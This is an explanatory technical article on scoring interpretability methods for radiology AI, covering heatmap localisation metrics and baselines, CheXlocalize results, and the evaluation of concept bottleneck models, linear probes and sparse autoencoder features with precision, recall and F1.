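The *hit rate* is the share of cases in which the heatmap's hottest pixel falls inside the outline. Because it uses only that pixel, it avoids arguments about edges and suits coarse maps better than IoU does. But as Selvaraju and colleagues point out, it measures only precision, so a map can score a hit on one patch of disease while missing three others. The hit rate also depends on the size of the abnormality, since a point chosen at random would hit the example lesion 1% of the time and the enlarged heart 15% of the time.

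*AUPRC*, the area under the curve of precision against recall, combines the results from every cut-off. The evaluator lowers the cut-off step by step, records precision and recall each time, and then multiplies each gain in recall by the precision at that step. With only four cut-offs, the calculation for another map of the same lesion might look like this:

| Cut-off | Pixels marked | Inside the outline | Precision | Recall | Gain in recall × precision |
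|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.8** | 500 | 300 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.180 |
| **0.5** | 2,000 | 700 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.140 |
| **0.2** | 8,000 | 900 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.022 |
| **0** | 102,400 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.001 |

The last column adds up to an AUPRC of about 0.34. Most of this comes from the hottest pixels, so a map scores well if it ranks the lesion above everything else, even if the map's faint outer parts spread widely. A random map scores about 0.01, which is the lesion's share of the image.

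A third option is the *share of heatmap mass* inside the outline, which is the heat inside the outline divided by the total heat in the image. Suppose the 1,000 lesion pixels have an average heat of 0.8 and the other 101,400 pixels each have a heat of 0.05. The lesion then contains 800 units of heat and the rest of the image 5,070, so the share is only 14%. At a cut-off of 0.5, the same map could have a precision of 100%, because thresholding would remove the faint heat outside the outline. The share of mass therefore penalises faint heat that a viewer might barely notice.

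How scores are combined across radiographs can also change the result. Suppose a heatmap method covers 9,000 of the 10,000 pixels in a large pleural effusion and none of the 500 pixels in a small one. Recall is 86% if the evaluator pools the pixels of both radiographs, but 45% if the evaluator calculates recall for each radiograph and averages the two. Pooling lets the large, easy cases dominate, so a study needs to state whether it pooled or averaged. The CheXlocalize study pooled pixels for precision and recall but averaged IoU over radiographs.

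### CheXlocalize: heatmaps against a second group of radiologists

In 2022 the CheXlocalize team compared seven heatmap methods with its human benchmark on ten findings. It tried Grad-CAM and two other methods with three types of network, and the remaining four methods with DenseNet-121 only. Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121 generally located the findings best, so the main results are for that combination. The classifier was an ensemble of 30 saved versions of the network, and each heatmap was the average of their maps.

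Averaged over the ten findings, the heatmaps had a 24.0% lower IoU than the benchmark radiologists (95% confidence interval 18.2% to 29.6%) and a 29.4% lower hit rate (23.1% to 35.5%). These are relative differences, so a fall from 0.50 to 0.38 would count as 24%. The results varied widely by finding, with IoU 76.2% lower for lung lesions, such as nodules and masses, but 128.1% higher for consolidation.

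The heatmaps had a significantly higher IoU than the radiologists on two findings, consolidation and atelectasis, but did not have a significantly higher hit rate on any finding. Their IoU was probably higher because both conditions have vague edges, which lowers the radiologists' IoU and makes it easy to beat.

The classifier detected support devices, such as pacemakers, catheters and chest tubes, almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.969, but its heatmaps located them poorly. Their IoU was 0.163 and their hit rate was 0.355, compared with a hit rate above 0.9 for the benchmark radiologists. The low IoU is understandable, because the classifier can detect a device from one end of one catheter, while the outline includes every device in full. The low hit rate is harder to explain. Catheters are much thinner than a cell of the heatmap, so the hottest point could easily land just beside one.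 The classifier may also have used the wires of heart monitors, which often accompany other devices and which the radiologists had been told to ignore.

The size and shape of the outlines explain much of the variation across findings. In the team's linear fits, IoU rose by 0.57 from the smallest outline to the largest and fell by 0.43 from the least elongated to the most elongated. A coarse grid would produce both trends even if the classifier always used the right pixels, and the team suspected that the maps' low resolution was partly responsible.

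The main results cover only true positives, the radiographs on which the classifier correctly detected the finding. But a doctor looking at a heatmap doesn't yet know whether the classifier is right. When the team also counted missed findings and false alarms, the heatmaps' IoU was significantly lower than the radiologists' for seven findings instead of five.

### Hit rates in 2026

In newer work on the same outlines, heatmaps still located findings less accurately than a radiologist did. Chapagai and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 at one hospital and tested it on 520 findings from the CheXlocalize benchmark. The hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline for 57.5% of them, compared with 88.8% for the point chosen by a benchmark radiologist. For a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into square patches and combines information across them, the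 figure was 38.1%. These results include findings that the classifiers missed, so they are not directly comparable with the 2022 hit rates.

Restricting the test to true positives doesn't always raise a heatmap's hit rate. The DenseNet-121's hit rate was 0.541 over all 827 outlined findings from the same hospital and rose to 0.687 on those the classifier had flagged, while the transformer's fell from 0.368 to 0.151. Reporting only true positives would make the difference between the two networks look much larger.

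The hit rate depends even more on the finding. The DenseNet-121's maps hit 96.4% of enlarged hearts at the hospital where it was trained, but only 5.3% of cases of pleural thickening in radiographs from Vietnam. Pleural thickening is usually a thin strip along the edge of the lung, while an enlarged heart is a large target in a predictable place. A dataset with many enlarged hearts will therefore produce a high overall hit rate for almost any method.

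A specially designed model can match radiologists at locating an easy finding and still fail on a hard one. *RadPRISM* (Drexel, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2026) split radiology reports into passages about 19 concepts and trained a model to match each passage with a view of the image specific to that concept. The model produces an attention map for each concept and was trained without outlines or boxes. On CheXlocalize, its hit rate for cardiomegaly was 0.983, compared with 0.972 for radiologists. Its hit rate for pneumothorax was 0.100, although it recognised the condition with an AUROC of 0.973.

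The benchmark contains only about ten cases of pneumothorax, so the score's confidence interval is wide, from 0 to 0.3. Drexel and colleagues think that the line marking the edge of the lung was too fine for the model's 518-pixel-wide input, and that the model probably relied on context such as a chest tube. If they are right, the low score reflects a fault in the model. The score alone can't confirm this, because a poor heatmap of a sound model would also miss the air.

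### An average of training outlines as a baseline

Radiologists provide an upper point of comparison. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) added a lower one that was surprisingly hard to beat. They tested eight heatmap methods on two public sets of chest radiographs, one with outlines of pneumothorax (246 test images with disease) and the other with boxes around pneumonia (601 test images with disease).

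The baseline was a map of where the disease usually appears, made by averaging all the outlines in the training and validation images. Each pixel's value is the share of those outlines that include it. Arun and colleagues used this same map as the heatmap for every test image, even though it contains no information about the individual image or the classifier.

They also trained separate networks on the outlines or boxes, to see how well a network could locate the disease when that was its only task. They used a U-Net, which labels each pixel, for pneumothorax and a RetinaNet, which draws boxes, for pneumonia. The table gives the average AUPRC for each.

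| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| **Worst heatmap method** | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| **Average of training outlines** | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| **Best heatmap method** | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| **Network trained to locate disease** | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which assigns heat to whole regions of similar pixels, performed best on both tasks and was the only one of the eight methods that significantly outperformed the average outline. On pneumothorax, Grad-CAM and two related methods did not differ significantly from the average outline, and the other four did worse. On pneumonia, the other seven methods all did worse than the average outline.

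The best method, XRAI, looks much stronger when compared with zero than with this baseline. It scored 0.519 on pneumonia, while the average outline scored 0.465 without using the radiograph. XRAI closed 41% of the gap between the average outline and the specialised network on pneumonia, and 31% on pneumothorax. Results also varied greatly from image to image. XRAI's standard deviation on pneumothorax was 0.240, larger than its mean, so the mean is a poor guide to how good the map will be for a particular patient.

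Even XRAI's higher score than the average outline's is weak evidence about the classifier, because XRAI's maps changed relatively little when Arun and colleagues replaced the classifier's learned weights with random ones. They also note that heatmaps were never intended to trace disease, and they recommend a detection or segmentation network for locating it.

### The baselines a study needs

The results suggest five comparisons, each of which rules out a different misreading of a score.

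| Baseline | Information it uses | Meaning if a heatmap scores no higher |
|---|---|---|
| **Random or uniform map** | None | The agreement could be chance |
| **Average of training outlines** | Usual position of the disease | The map adds nothing to typical anatomy |
| **Map made without the classifier** | The image | The agreement is no evidence about the classifier |
| **Second group of radiologists** | The image and expert judgement | The map may be as good as the labels can show |
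| **Network trained on the outlines** | The image and other outlines | A dedicated locator would do at least as well |

Random and average maps take almost no work to produce, so every study that scores heatmaps should include both, separately for each finding. The evaluator should build the average from training images only, because an average that included the test outlines would contain part of the answer. The third baseline is the kind that Qiu used, which did about as well as class activation mapping. It takes more work, but any study that draws conclusions about a classifier needs it. A second group of radiologists and a specialised network are more expensive, and they matter most for claims that heatmaps are good enough for clinical use.

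If a heatmap beats every baseline in the table, anatomy, image contrast or chance alone can't explain its score, but this doesn't show that the heatmap is faithful.

### Activation precision in IAIA-BL

IoU is as unsuitable as recall for IAIA-BL, the breast-mass classifier from Barnett and colleagues, because both penalise a map for marking only part of the margin. Barnett and colleagues therefore proposed *activation precision*, which scores a separate map for each of the model's stored examples, called prototypes:

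activation precision = hottest 5% of pixels that lie inside the radiologist's region / all of the hottest 5% of pixels

They average this over every prototype of the correct margin type on every test image. The 5% cut-off matches the model's own procedure, which scores each prototype using the 5% of grid cells most similar to it.

Activation precision is ordinary pixel precision with a fixed marked area, which limits how high the score can be for small regions. On an image of 320 by 320 pixels, the hottest 5% is 5,120 pixels, so the score could not exceed 0.20 for the 1,000-pixel lesion. IAIA-BL works on crops around the mass, which reduces the problem. But the radiologist's finer marks cover less of the crop than the whole mass does, which may explain part of the fall from 0.94 to 0.41.

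| Model and map | Precision against the whole mass | Precision against finer marks |
|---|---|---|
| **IAIA-BL** | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| **ProtoPNet, the earlier design it builds on** | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| **VGG-16 with Grad-CAM** | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| **VGG-16 with Grad-CAM++** | 0.53 | 0.24 |

IAIA-BL clearly leads on the whole mass. Its lead on the finer marks is less certain, because the interval for Grad-CAM (0.05 to 0.43) includes IAIA-BL's score. The VGG-16, a standard network, classified margins about as accurately as IAIA-BL (AUROC 0.947 against 0.951), so the difference is in the heatmaps.

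The comparison is also uneven, because only IAIA-BL was trained on the radiologist's marks. During training, the developers penalised prototypes for responding outside the marked region. They had fine marks for only 30 images and used outlines of the whole mass for others. Activation precision then measured the behaviour this penalty had encouraged, using new images. The high score shows that the behaviour generalised to new patients, but it is not independent evidence that a classifier trained without the marks would respond to the mass.

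An advantage of IAIA-BL over a classifier with a heatmap added afterwards is that its maps are part of its calculation. It computes the margin type only from the prototype scores, so moving the response into the mass changes which cells determine the answer, although not necessarily which pixels.

### Training a classifier to produce heatmaps that agree

Developers can add the same kind of penalty to an ordinary classifier. The training objective becomes:

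total loss = classification loss + α × share of the marked heat outside the radiologist's boxes

The number α sets how much the heatmap counts relative to the diagnosis. In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) trained 224 versions of DenseNet-121 on seven findings from VinDr-CXR, varying α and the score from which Grad-CAM computed the map. They reported three measures:

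- the share of the hottest half of the pixels that lay inside the boxes
- the share of total heatmap mass inside the boxes
- coverage, the share of boxes in which the map marked at least 1% of the pixels

As α rose from 0.25 to 1, the share of mass inside the boxes increased, but coverage fell, with more boxes containing almost no heat. Models trained without the penalty had fairly high coverage because their maps spread over so much of the image that they touched most boxes. Surprisingly, the share for the hottest half also fell as α rose, even though the penalty was designed to increase that measure. Median classification accuracy stayed stable, although the mean dropped slightly.

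Reporting only the share of mass would have hidden the loss of coverage. The penalty doesn't measure coverage either, since a map with a single hot cell inside a box incurs no penalty. Faruqui and Dubey accept this deliberately, because a box contains healthy tissue and a penalty for leaving part of it unmarked would train the model to spread heat over that tissue.

A heatmap can also score well by marking the wrong finding, because a radiograph often shows several. If the evaluator merges all the boxes, a heatmap for pleural effusion gets credit for marking an enlarged heart. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, therefore made a separate map for each of 14 findings and compared it only with the boxes for that finding. They tested four networks on 1,500 VinDr-CXR images, with and without the penalty.

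| Network | Heat inside the boxes, without penalty | Heat inside the boxes, with penalty (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **EfficientNet-B1** | 0.140 | 0.625 |
| **ViT-B/16** | 0.052 | 0.551 |
| **ViT-B/32** | 0.060 | 0.403 |
| **Swin-B** | 0.095 | 0.570 |

Faruqui and Dubey trained each version only once, but such large gains are unlikely to be noise. Classification changed much less. Mean average precision, which summarises how well a network ranks images with a finding above those without it, rose by 0.03 to 0.07 for three networks and was nearly unchanged for ViT-B/32. Where several readers had boxed the same finding, the reference combined all their boxes, which made the task easier because a larger target contains a larger share of the heat.

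The gains do not establish that the classifiers now rely on the disease. The same Grad-CAM map was both the training target and the main test, and Faruqui and Dubey say that the improvement is not direct evidence of faithfulness. In the chest drain example, a network could learn to carry information about the drain into the cells over the air, because cells late in a network combine information from a wide area. The heat would then fall inside the box even though the diagnosis still depended on the drain. The penalty may equally have taught the network to use the air, and the score would be high in both cases.

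A map from a different heatmap method would provide a somewhat more independent check, since the network was not trained to improve that map. The baseline also needs to change. A classifier trained on thousands of boxes has had the same help as the RetinaNet that Arun and colleagues trained, so a fair test of how well it locates disease would compare it with that kind of network as well as with classifiers trained without boxes.

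## Scoring concept detectors against labelled findings

Unlike a heatmap, a concept detector names what it detects, so it can distinguish a chest drain from the air around it. But its agreement with radiologists means little unless the name accurately describes the underlying activation. The three main kinds of detector get these names in different ways.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a fixed list of named findings, called concepts, and then predicts the diagnosis from those findings alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one from a standard network by giving one layer one unit per concept and penalising errors on the concepts during training. Such a model has two scores, task accuracy for the diagnosis and concept accuracy for the findings.

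Koh and colleagues tested the design on about 36,000 knee radiographs, for which radiologists had graded ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The bottleneck models predicted the severity of arthritis about as well as a standard network. Their root mean square error on the concepts was about 0.53.

A model can diagnose well while predicting its concepts poorly. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, Ma and Gilhuijs (2026) trained bottleneck models on mammograms of breast masses, with concept labels for only 0% to 20% of patients. Averaged over these tests, a standard bottleneck had an AUROC of 0.819 for malignancy but only 0.585 for the concepts, not far above guessing. With no concept labels, nothing in the training ties a unit to its name, so the unit can carry any information that helps the diagnosis (concept leakage). When they built in how often each concept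 occurs in benign and malignant masses, concept AUROC rose to 0.716 and diagnostic performance barely changed.

Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, reversed the usual link between concepts and diagnosis. For their model, XpertCausal, a radiologist listed which of 11 concepts each disease can produce, such as absent lung markings in pneumothorax. The model learned the strength of each permitted link. It calculates the probability of a concept in a patient with two diseases as:

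probability of the concept = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − strength of first link) × (1 − strength of second link)

The leak is the chance that the concept appears for a reason other than the linked diseases. If the leak for lung opacities is 0.1, and the links from pneumonia and heart failure have strengths of 0.3 and 0.2, a patient with both diseases would have opacities with a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.50. XpertCausal then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each combination of diseases from the predicted concepts.

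Some bottleneck models also contain units that don't correspond to a named concept. Wang, Hou and Chen (2024), in *Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis*, added such units to bring diagnostic accuracy closer to an ordinary network's. There are no radiologists' labels to score these units against, so concept accuracy covers only part of the information that reaches the diagnosis.

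### Linear probes and concept activation vectors

A *linear probe* looks for a concept in a model that developers trained without concept labels. The evaluator records the activations in one layer for many labelled images and fits a weight to each activation:

concept score = weight 1 × activation 1 + weight 2 × activation 2 + … + constant

The probe can then detect the concept in new images. Koh and colleagues fitted probes to a standard network that graded arthritis well on the knee radiographs. The probes predicted the radiologists' concepts from a weighted sum of the network's activations, with a typical error of 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for the bottleneck models.

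Probes do better on some models. Drexel and colleagues fitted a probe for each of their 19 chest concepts and reached an average AUROC of 0.890. Their model scored nearly as well (0.868) without probes, by comparing each image with phrases about the concept. But when Ma and Gilhuijs tried this method with two other medical models on fine descriptors of tumours, such as margin shape, the AUROC was around 0.50.

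A *concept activation vector* is the same set of weights treated as a direction in the space of the model's activations. An evaluator can assess whether the model uses the concept by measuring how quickly the diagnosis score changes along that direction. The direction still depends on the labels used to find it. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), these labels come from a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. Any labelling mistake it makes consistently about a concept becomes part of the vector.

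Probes can also succeed for an irrelevant reason. If most images with a fracture show limbs and most images without one show chests, a "fracture" probe could learn to recognise limbs. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* avoids this by training separate probes for chest radiographs and for bone and joint radiographs.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder produces detectors before anyone has decided what they detect. Nakka (2025), in *Mammo-SAE*, trained one on a mammography model that describes each patch of an image with 2,048 numbers. The autoencoder turns these into 16,384 features, sets negative values to zero and tries to rebuild the original numbers. Its training minimises two quantities at once:

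loss = reconstruction error + λ × total activation of the features

A larger λ leaves fewer features active at a time. This is meant to make each active feature respond to a single thing, such as a mass, but the loss has no term for radiological findings.

The features therefore need names after training. One approach is to compare their activations with labels and name each feature after the closest match. Another is to show a language model the images or reports on which a feature is most active and ask what they have in common. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues used both approaches on MedCLIP, a model of chest radiographs (*MedSAE*, 2025). Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues used a language model to name features of MAIRA-2, which writes radiology reports (*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, 2025).

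*CXR-LanIC* (Tang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) used a variant called a transcoder, which predicts a classifier's internal activations from a different input. That input combined the radiograph with the text of its report, which makes the features harder to interpret. A feature that is active whenever a patient has a pleural effusion may be responding to the fluid on the image or to the word "effusion" in the report.

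### From an activation to precision and recall

The procedure for scoring a unit is similar for all three kinds of detector:

1. Run the model on a set of labelled images, the matching set, and reduce each unit's activation to one number per image.
2. Choose a cut-off above which the unit counts as firing.
3. Compare the units with the labels and pick the unit that best matches each concept.
4. Keep the unit, cut-off and name unchanged, and calculate precision and recall on images from other patients.

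Training a bottleneck model or a probe already matches a unit or a weighted sum to each concept, so the evaluator can skip the third step. The fourth step applies to every kind of detector, because a match made on one set of images partly reflects chance patterns in that set, especially when the evaluator has searched thousands of features.

When a model has a separate activation for every patch of an image, it matters how those activations are combined into one value for the image. Nakka averaged over all patches, which can hide a unit that responds strongly but only to a few specks of calcification. Taking the highest activation instead would preserve that response, but one stray patch could then make the unit count as active.

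For the cut-off, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, counted any activation above zero as firing. They then gave each concept the unit with the highest *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A precision of 0.90 with a recall of 0.10 gives an F1 of 0.18, although their plain average is 0.50.

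One unit per concept may be too few, because sparse autoencoders often split a concept across several units. Klotz and colleagues also built groups of units, using photographs of birds and everyday scenes. Their method picks the unit that best matches the concept, sets aside the labelled images it covers, and then picks the unit that best matches the rest. It repeats this until adding another unit no longer improves F1. The group counts as active if any of its units is active.

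Suppose 100 images in a matching set show a chest drain. One unit responds mainly to drains on the left, and another mainly to drains on the right.

| | Fires with a drain | Fires without a drain | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Left-sided unit** | 45 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| **Right-sided unit** | 40 | 5 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| **Either unit** | 85 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

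If the evaluator scored only the left-sided unit, the model would appear to miss more than half of the drains. The group has much higher recall at almost the same precision, because the two units fire on different images. Klotz and colleagues recommend giving precision more weight than recall when choosing each unit for a group, since the other units can cover the images that one misses.

### Present, in one unit, and correctly named

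A high score for a concept detector may support any of three claims, which need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the model contains some information about the concept. A linear probe can establish this if it predicts the labels well for new patients. The probe needs a baseline, because even an untrained network preserves some information about an image. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on CT and MRI images, using both trained models and a model with random weights. The features from the random model still identified anatomy with an AUROC of 0.606 to 0.651, compared with about 0.91 for the trained models' own activations. A probe with an AUROC of 0.65 would therefore be weak evidence that training had taught a model anything about the concept.

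The claim that one unit carries the concept is stronger. A probe can't show this, because it may combine small contributions from hundreds of units. The evaluator has to score the unit alone, and low recall may mean that the concept is spread over several units. Bouzid and colleagues found apparent repetition even among their best features. Two had names about atelectasis, and two others had the same name, which referred to a raised diaphragm. An explanation that lists only one of the atelectasis features would miss cases that the model represented elsewhere.

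To a radiologist, the most important claim about a unit is that its name is right. A unit can match the labels for a concept without responding to the concept itself. On the NIH ChestX-ray14 test images, for example, a unit that responded only to chest drains could reach a recall of 63% for pneumothorax. If the labels didn't include drains, an automatic matching procedure might well name this unit "pneumothorax".

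Something similar may have happened in MedSAE. The name for one feature describes a severe pneumothorax on the right side, air under the skin, and "multiple lines/tubes in place". The feature could respond to the pneumothorax, the tubes or both. An evaluator could compare its activation on radiographs with both findings, only a pneumothorax, only tubes, and neither. If it activates on tubes without a pneumothorax but not on a pneumothorax without tubes, the name should be "tubes". This comparison requires labels for the likely confounders as well as the disease.

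### What recent radiology studies checked

Five recent systems show how differently researchers have tested concepts in radiology. In the table, macro AUROC is the unweighted average of each concept's AUROC.

| System | Images | Main result | Reference for that result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **XpertCausal** | 40,083 chest radiographs from MIMIC-CXR | Macro AUROC of 0.80 for 11 concepts | Labels that a program mined from reports |
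| **Mammo-SAE** | About 20,000 mammograms from VinDr-Mammo | Ten features per finding, with location scores from 0 to 0.32 | Radiologists' boxes |
| **MedSAE** | Chest radiographs from CheXpert | 21 features whose names passed 70% accuracy | A vision-language model, MedGemma |
| **CXR-LanIC** | About 260,000 chest radiographs from MIMIC-CXR | About 5,000 unnamed patterns; classifier accuracy of 0.88 | Mined labels for the diagnoses; none for names |
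| **Sparse autoencoder on MAIRA-2** | Radiographs and reports from MIMIC-CXR | 288 of 16,384 features with an F1 above 0.75 | A language model, GPT-4o, reading text only |

Only Mammo-SAE used marks radiologists had made on the images. Nakka drew a box around the highest-valued 5% of each feature's map and counted the box as correct if its IoU with the radiologist's box was at least 0.25. Average precision for location varied widely among the ten features most active for each finding. For masses, four features scored between 0.29 and 0.32, but three scored zero.

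Nakka ranked the features by their average activation on images with a finding, which explains some of the low scores. A feature can rank high this way even if it is just as active on images without the finding. One of the ten features for calcification responded to the image background and was active whether or not there was any calcification. Ranking by the difference in activation between the two groups of images, or by F1, would probably have excluded it.

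Radiologists had a less direct role in the XpertCausal result. A radiologist refined the list of concepts, and the program searched for phrases from radiologist-curated lists, but nobody labelled the radiographs for the study. The same program supplied the training and test labels, which may have raised the score. The AUROC averaged 0.80 but ranged from 0.72 for consolidation to 0.91 for "unremarkable", with 0.76 for absent lung markings.

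MedGemma named each MedSAE feature from the radiographs that activated it most. It then received the name with a balanced mix of activating and non-activating radiographs and had to identify the ones that matched, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy exceeded 70% for 21 MedSAE features and two of MedCLIP's own units, but MedSAE has 16 times as many units and so more chances of a high score. Renzulli and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they shuffled the names among the features, so the names contain some information about the features. But MedGemma both wrote and tested the names, and if it confuses edema with infection, it could make the same mistake in both steps. Renzulli and colleagues say that medical experts still need to validate the features.

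Bouzid and colleagues gave GPT-4o only text, because they doubted that it could read radiographs reliably. For each feature, GPT-4o wrote a name based on 50 examples, then used that name to predict whether the feature would fire on up to 200 others. The highest F1 they quote is 0.96, for the name "findings related to chest tube placement or removal". This shows that the feature tracks text about chest tubes, but not that it responds to a tube on a radiograph. About 46% of all features scored below 0.5, which is roughly the level of guessing.

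Bouzid and colleagues treated the feature's activation as the truth and GPT-4o's answer as the prediction, and found that recall was consistently higher than precision. This section reverses those roles, which swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged, so precision is higher here. When a feature is active, the text usually matches its name, but the text also matches the name in many samples where the feature is inactive. The features might do worse on ordinary cases, since the test compared only the strongest fifth of activations with samples where the feature was completely inactive.

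CXR-LanIC has no score for its concepts yet because they have not been named. Its accuracy of 0.88 is for the underlying classifier, which predicts diagnoses. Tang and colleagues filtered about 1.5 million candidate units down to 5,000 and sorted them into groups such as cardiac, pleural and device. They still planned to name the units with a language model and have radiologists evaluate the explanations.

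Wesp and colleagues had MedGemma choose each feature's name from five candidates. It ranked the correct name first for 83 of 100 features from one model and 70 of 100 from another, compared with 20 expected from guessing. The task was fairly easy, because the wrong names came from randomly chosen features and could describe a different part of the body. MedGemma also chose using the same images from which it had written the correct name, so the result doesn't show that the names hold for new images.

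*MedConcept* (2026) describes using MedGemma to classify each concept found in a CT scan as supported by the radiology report, contradicted by it, or unclear. Because reports are incomplete, a concept without support in the text may still be correct.

Clinicians have examined outputs closer to what a user would see. Drexel and colleagues asked six radiology residents, supervised by two senior radiologists, to assess their model's answers on 200 radiographs. According to the residents, the model was right about whether a concept was present 83% of the time, but only 55% of the time for fractures. These figures also count correct "absent" answers, so they are not precision. In *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024), a radiologist checked 165 sentences from 30 reports, some of them written from sparse autoencoder features. This tested the finished reports rather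 than the feature names, because a language model had combined several features into each report.

### Scoring a ranked list of concepts

Many explanations are short lists of concepts with the most important first. The evaluator compares the first *k* concepts with the set that a radiologist marked:

precision at *k* = marked concepts in the first *k* / *k*

recall at *k* = marked concepts in the first *k* / all marked concepts

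Suppose a model has 11 concepts, as XpertCausal does, and a radiologist marks three of them on a radiograph: pleural disease, absent lung markings and an enlarged heart. The model ranks these first, third and sixth. If the concepts were ranked at random, the top *k* would include an average of 3*k*/11 marked concepts. The expected precision would be 3/11, or 0.27, for every *k*, and the expected recall would be *k*/11.

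| List length | Model's precision | Model's recall | Random precision | Random recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| **2** | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| **3** | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| **5** | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| **6** | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| **11** | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

A recall of 0.67 is well above chance for a list of three concepts but much less impressive for a list of five, where a random list would average 0.45. A list of all eleven concepts always has perfect recall. If three concepts are marked, the precision of a list of five can't exceed 0.60, even if it ranks all three at the top.

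Rafferty and colleagues plotted recall, but not precision, for lists of one to five concepts. XpertCausal had the highest recall for the shortest lists, while a version without the radiologist's restrictions was slightly ahead at five concepts. The team reasonably gives more weight to short lists, because clinicians need only a few relevant findings. But a researcher who chose the list length after seeing the results could have reported either version as better.

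The marked set and the list must also use the same criterion for including a concept. XpertCausal ranks concepts by how much they support the predicted diseases, but the reference contained every concept mentioned in the report. In the example, the radiologist marked an enlarged heart because it was present. If the model predicted only pneumothorax, the enlarged heart would not support that prediction, and XpertCausal's structure permits no link between the two. The list would lose recall for correctly leaving out the heart. A fairer reference would contain the findings that the radiologist considers evidence for the predicted diagnosis.

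### Choosing and reporting the length

The evaluator should fix the length of the concept list before looking at the test results, preferably at the number of concepts the clinician will see. XpertXAI, the earlier model that Rafferty and colleagues compare with their own, displays two concepts, so its main result should be precision and recall at two. If the display has no fixed length, the evaluator can choose one using separate development images. Plotting precision and recall at every length is also useful because it shows whether a different choice would have changed the conclusion.

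Some systems instead list every concept whose score passes a cut-off. The evaluator should choose the cut-off on development images and report the average, minimum and maximum number of concepts per list. Otherwise a system could raise its recall by producing longer lists.

If an explanation lists as many concepts as the radiologist marked, precision and recall are equal, which makes models easier to compare. In the example, both would be 0.67 at a length of three. But a clinic could not set the length this way, because it would need the radiologist's answer before displaying the explanation.

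A reader also needs the total number of concepts and the average number marked per image to work out the chance level. A second baseline is a fixed list of the most common concepts in the training data, the counterpart of an average outline for heatmaps. This list ignores the image but may score well above a random list when a few findings are very common.

Evaluators should report results for healthy radiographs separately. In Rafferty and colleagues' scheme, the only concept marked on such an image may be "unremarkable", so a model that ranks it first has perfect recall with a list of one concept. If the test set contains many healthy images, a model could achieve a high average this way while ranking the signs of disease poorly. If the vocabulary has no such concept, recall is undefined for healthy images, and evaluators should report false alarms per image instead of leaving these images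 out.

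## How precision and recall mislead in concept detection

Precision and recall can mislead even when an evaluator counts a concept detector's hits and errors correctly, because they also depend on what the evaluator treats as the truth, which images the test includes and how many units were candidates to be named after the concept.

### Swapped definitions

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) compared 18 measures of whether a name fits a unit. Like Bouzid and colleagues, they treat the unit's activation as the truth, which swaps precision and recall compared with treating the radiologist's labels as the truth.

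Either the radiologist's labels or the unit's activations can be treated as ground truth. Oikarinen and colleagues call this choice arbitrary and note that earlier studies have made it both ways. When the labels are ground truth, a score that divides by the number of images on which the unit fires is precision, whatever a study calls it. F1, IoU, accuracy and correlation are the same under either choice, but AUROC and AUPRC are not.

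### Names that are too broad or too narrow

Oikarinen and colleagues use the example of a unit that fires only on pets. A similar example works for chest radiographs. Suppose six radiographs show one finding each: a pneumothorax, a pleural effusion, another pneumothorax, a lung nodule, an enlarged heart and a rib fracture. A unit fires on only the first three, so its correct name is "pleural disease". The table shows the scores for four possible names when the labels are treated as the truth.

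| Name | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pneumothorax** | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| **Pleural effusion** | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| **Pleural disease (correct)** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Any abnormality** | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Precision is perfect for "any abnormality" because every radiograph on which the unit fires is abnormal. Recall is perfect for "pneumothorax" because the unit fires on both cases. IoU is perfect only for the correct name. An evaluator who reported only precision could name the unit far too broadly, and one who reported only recall could name it too narrowly.

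Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests. The *missing-labels test* removes a random half of a concept's positive labels, which imitates a name that is too narrow. The *extra-labels test* doubles the number of positive labels by adding them to random images, which imitates a name that is too broad. Either change makes the labels fit the unit less well, so a reliable measure should give a lower score. A measure passes a test if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units.

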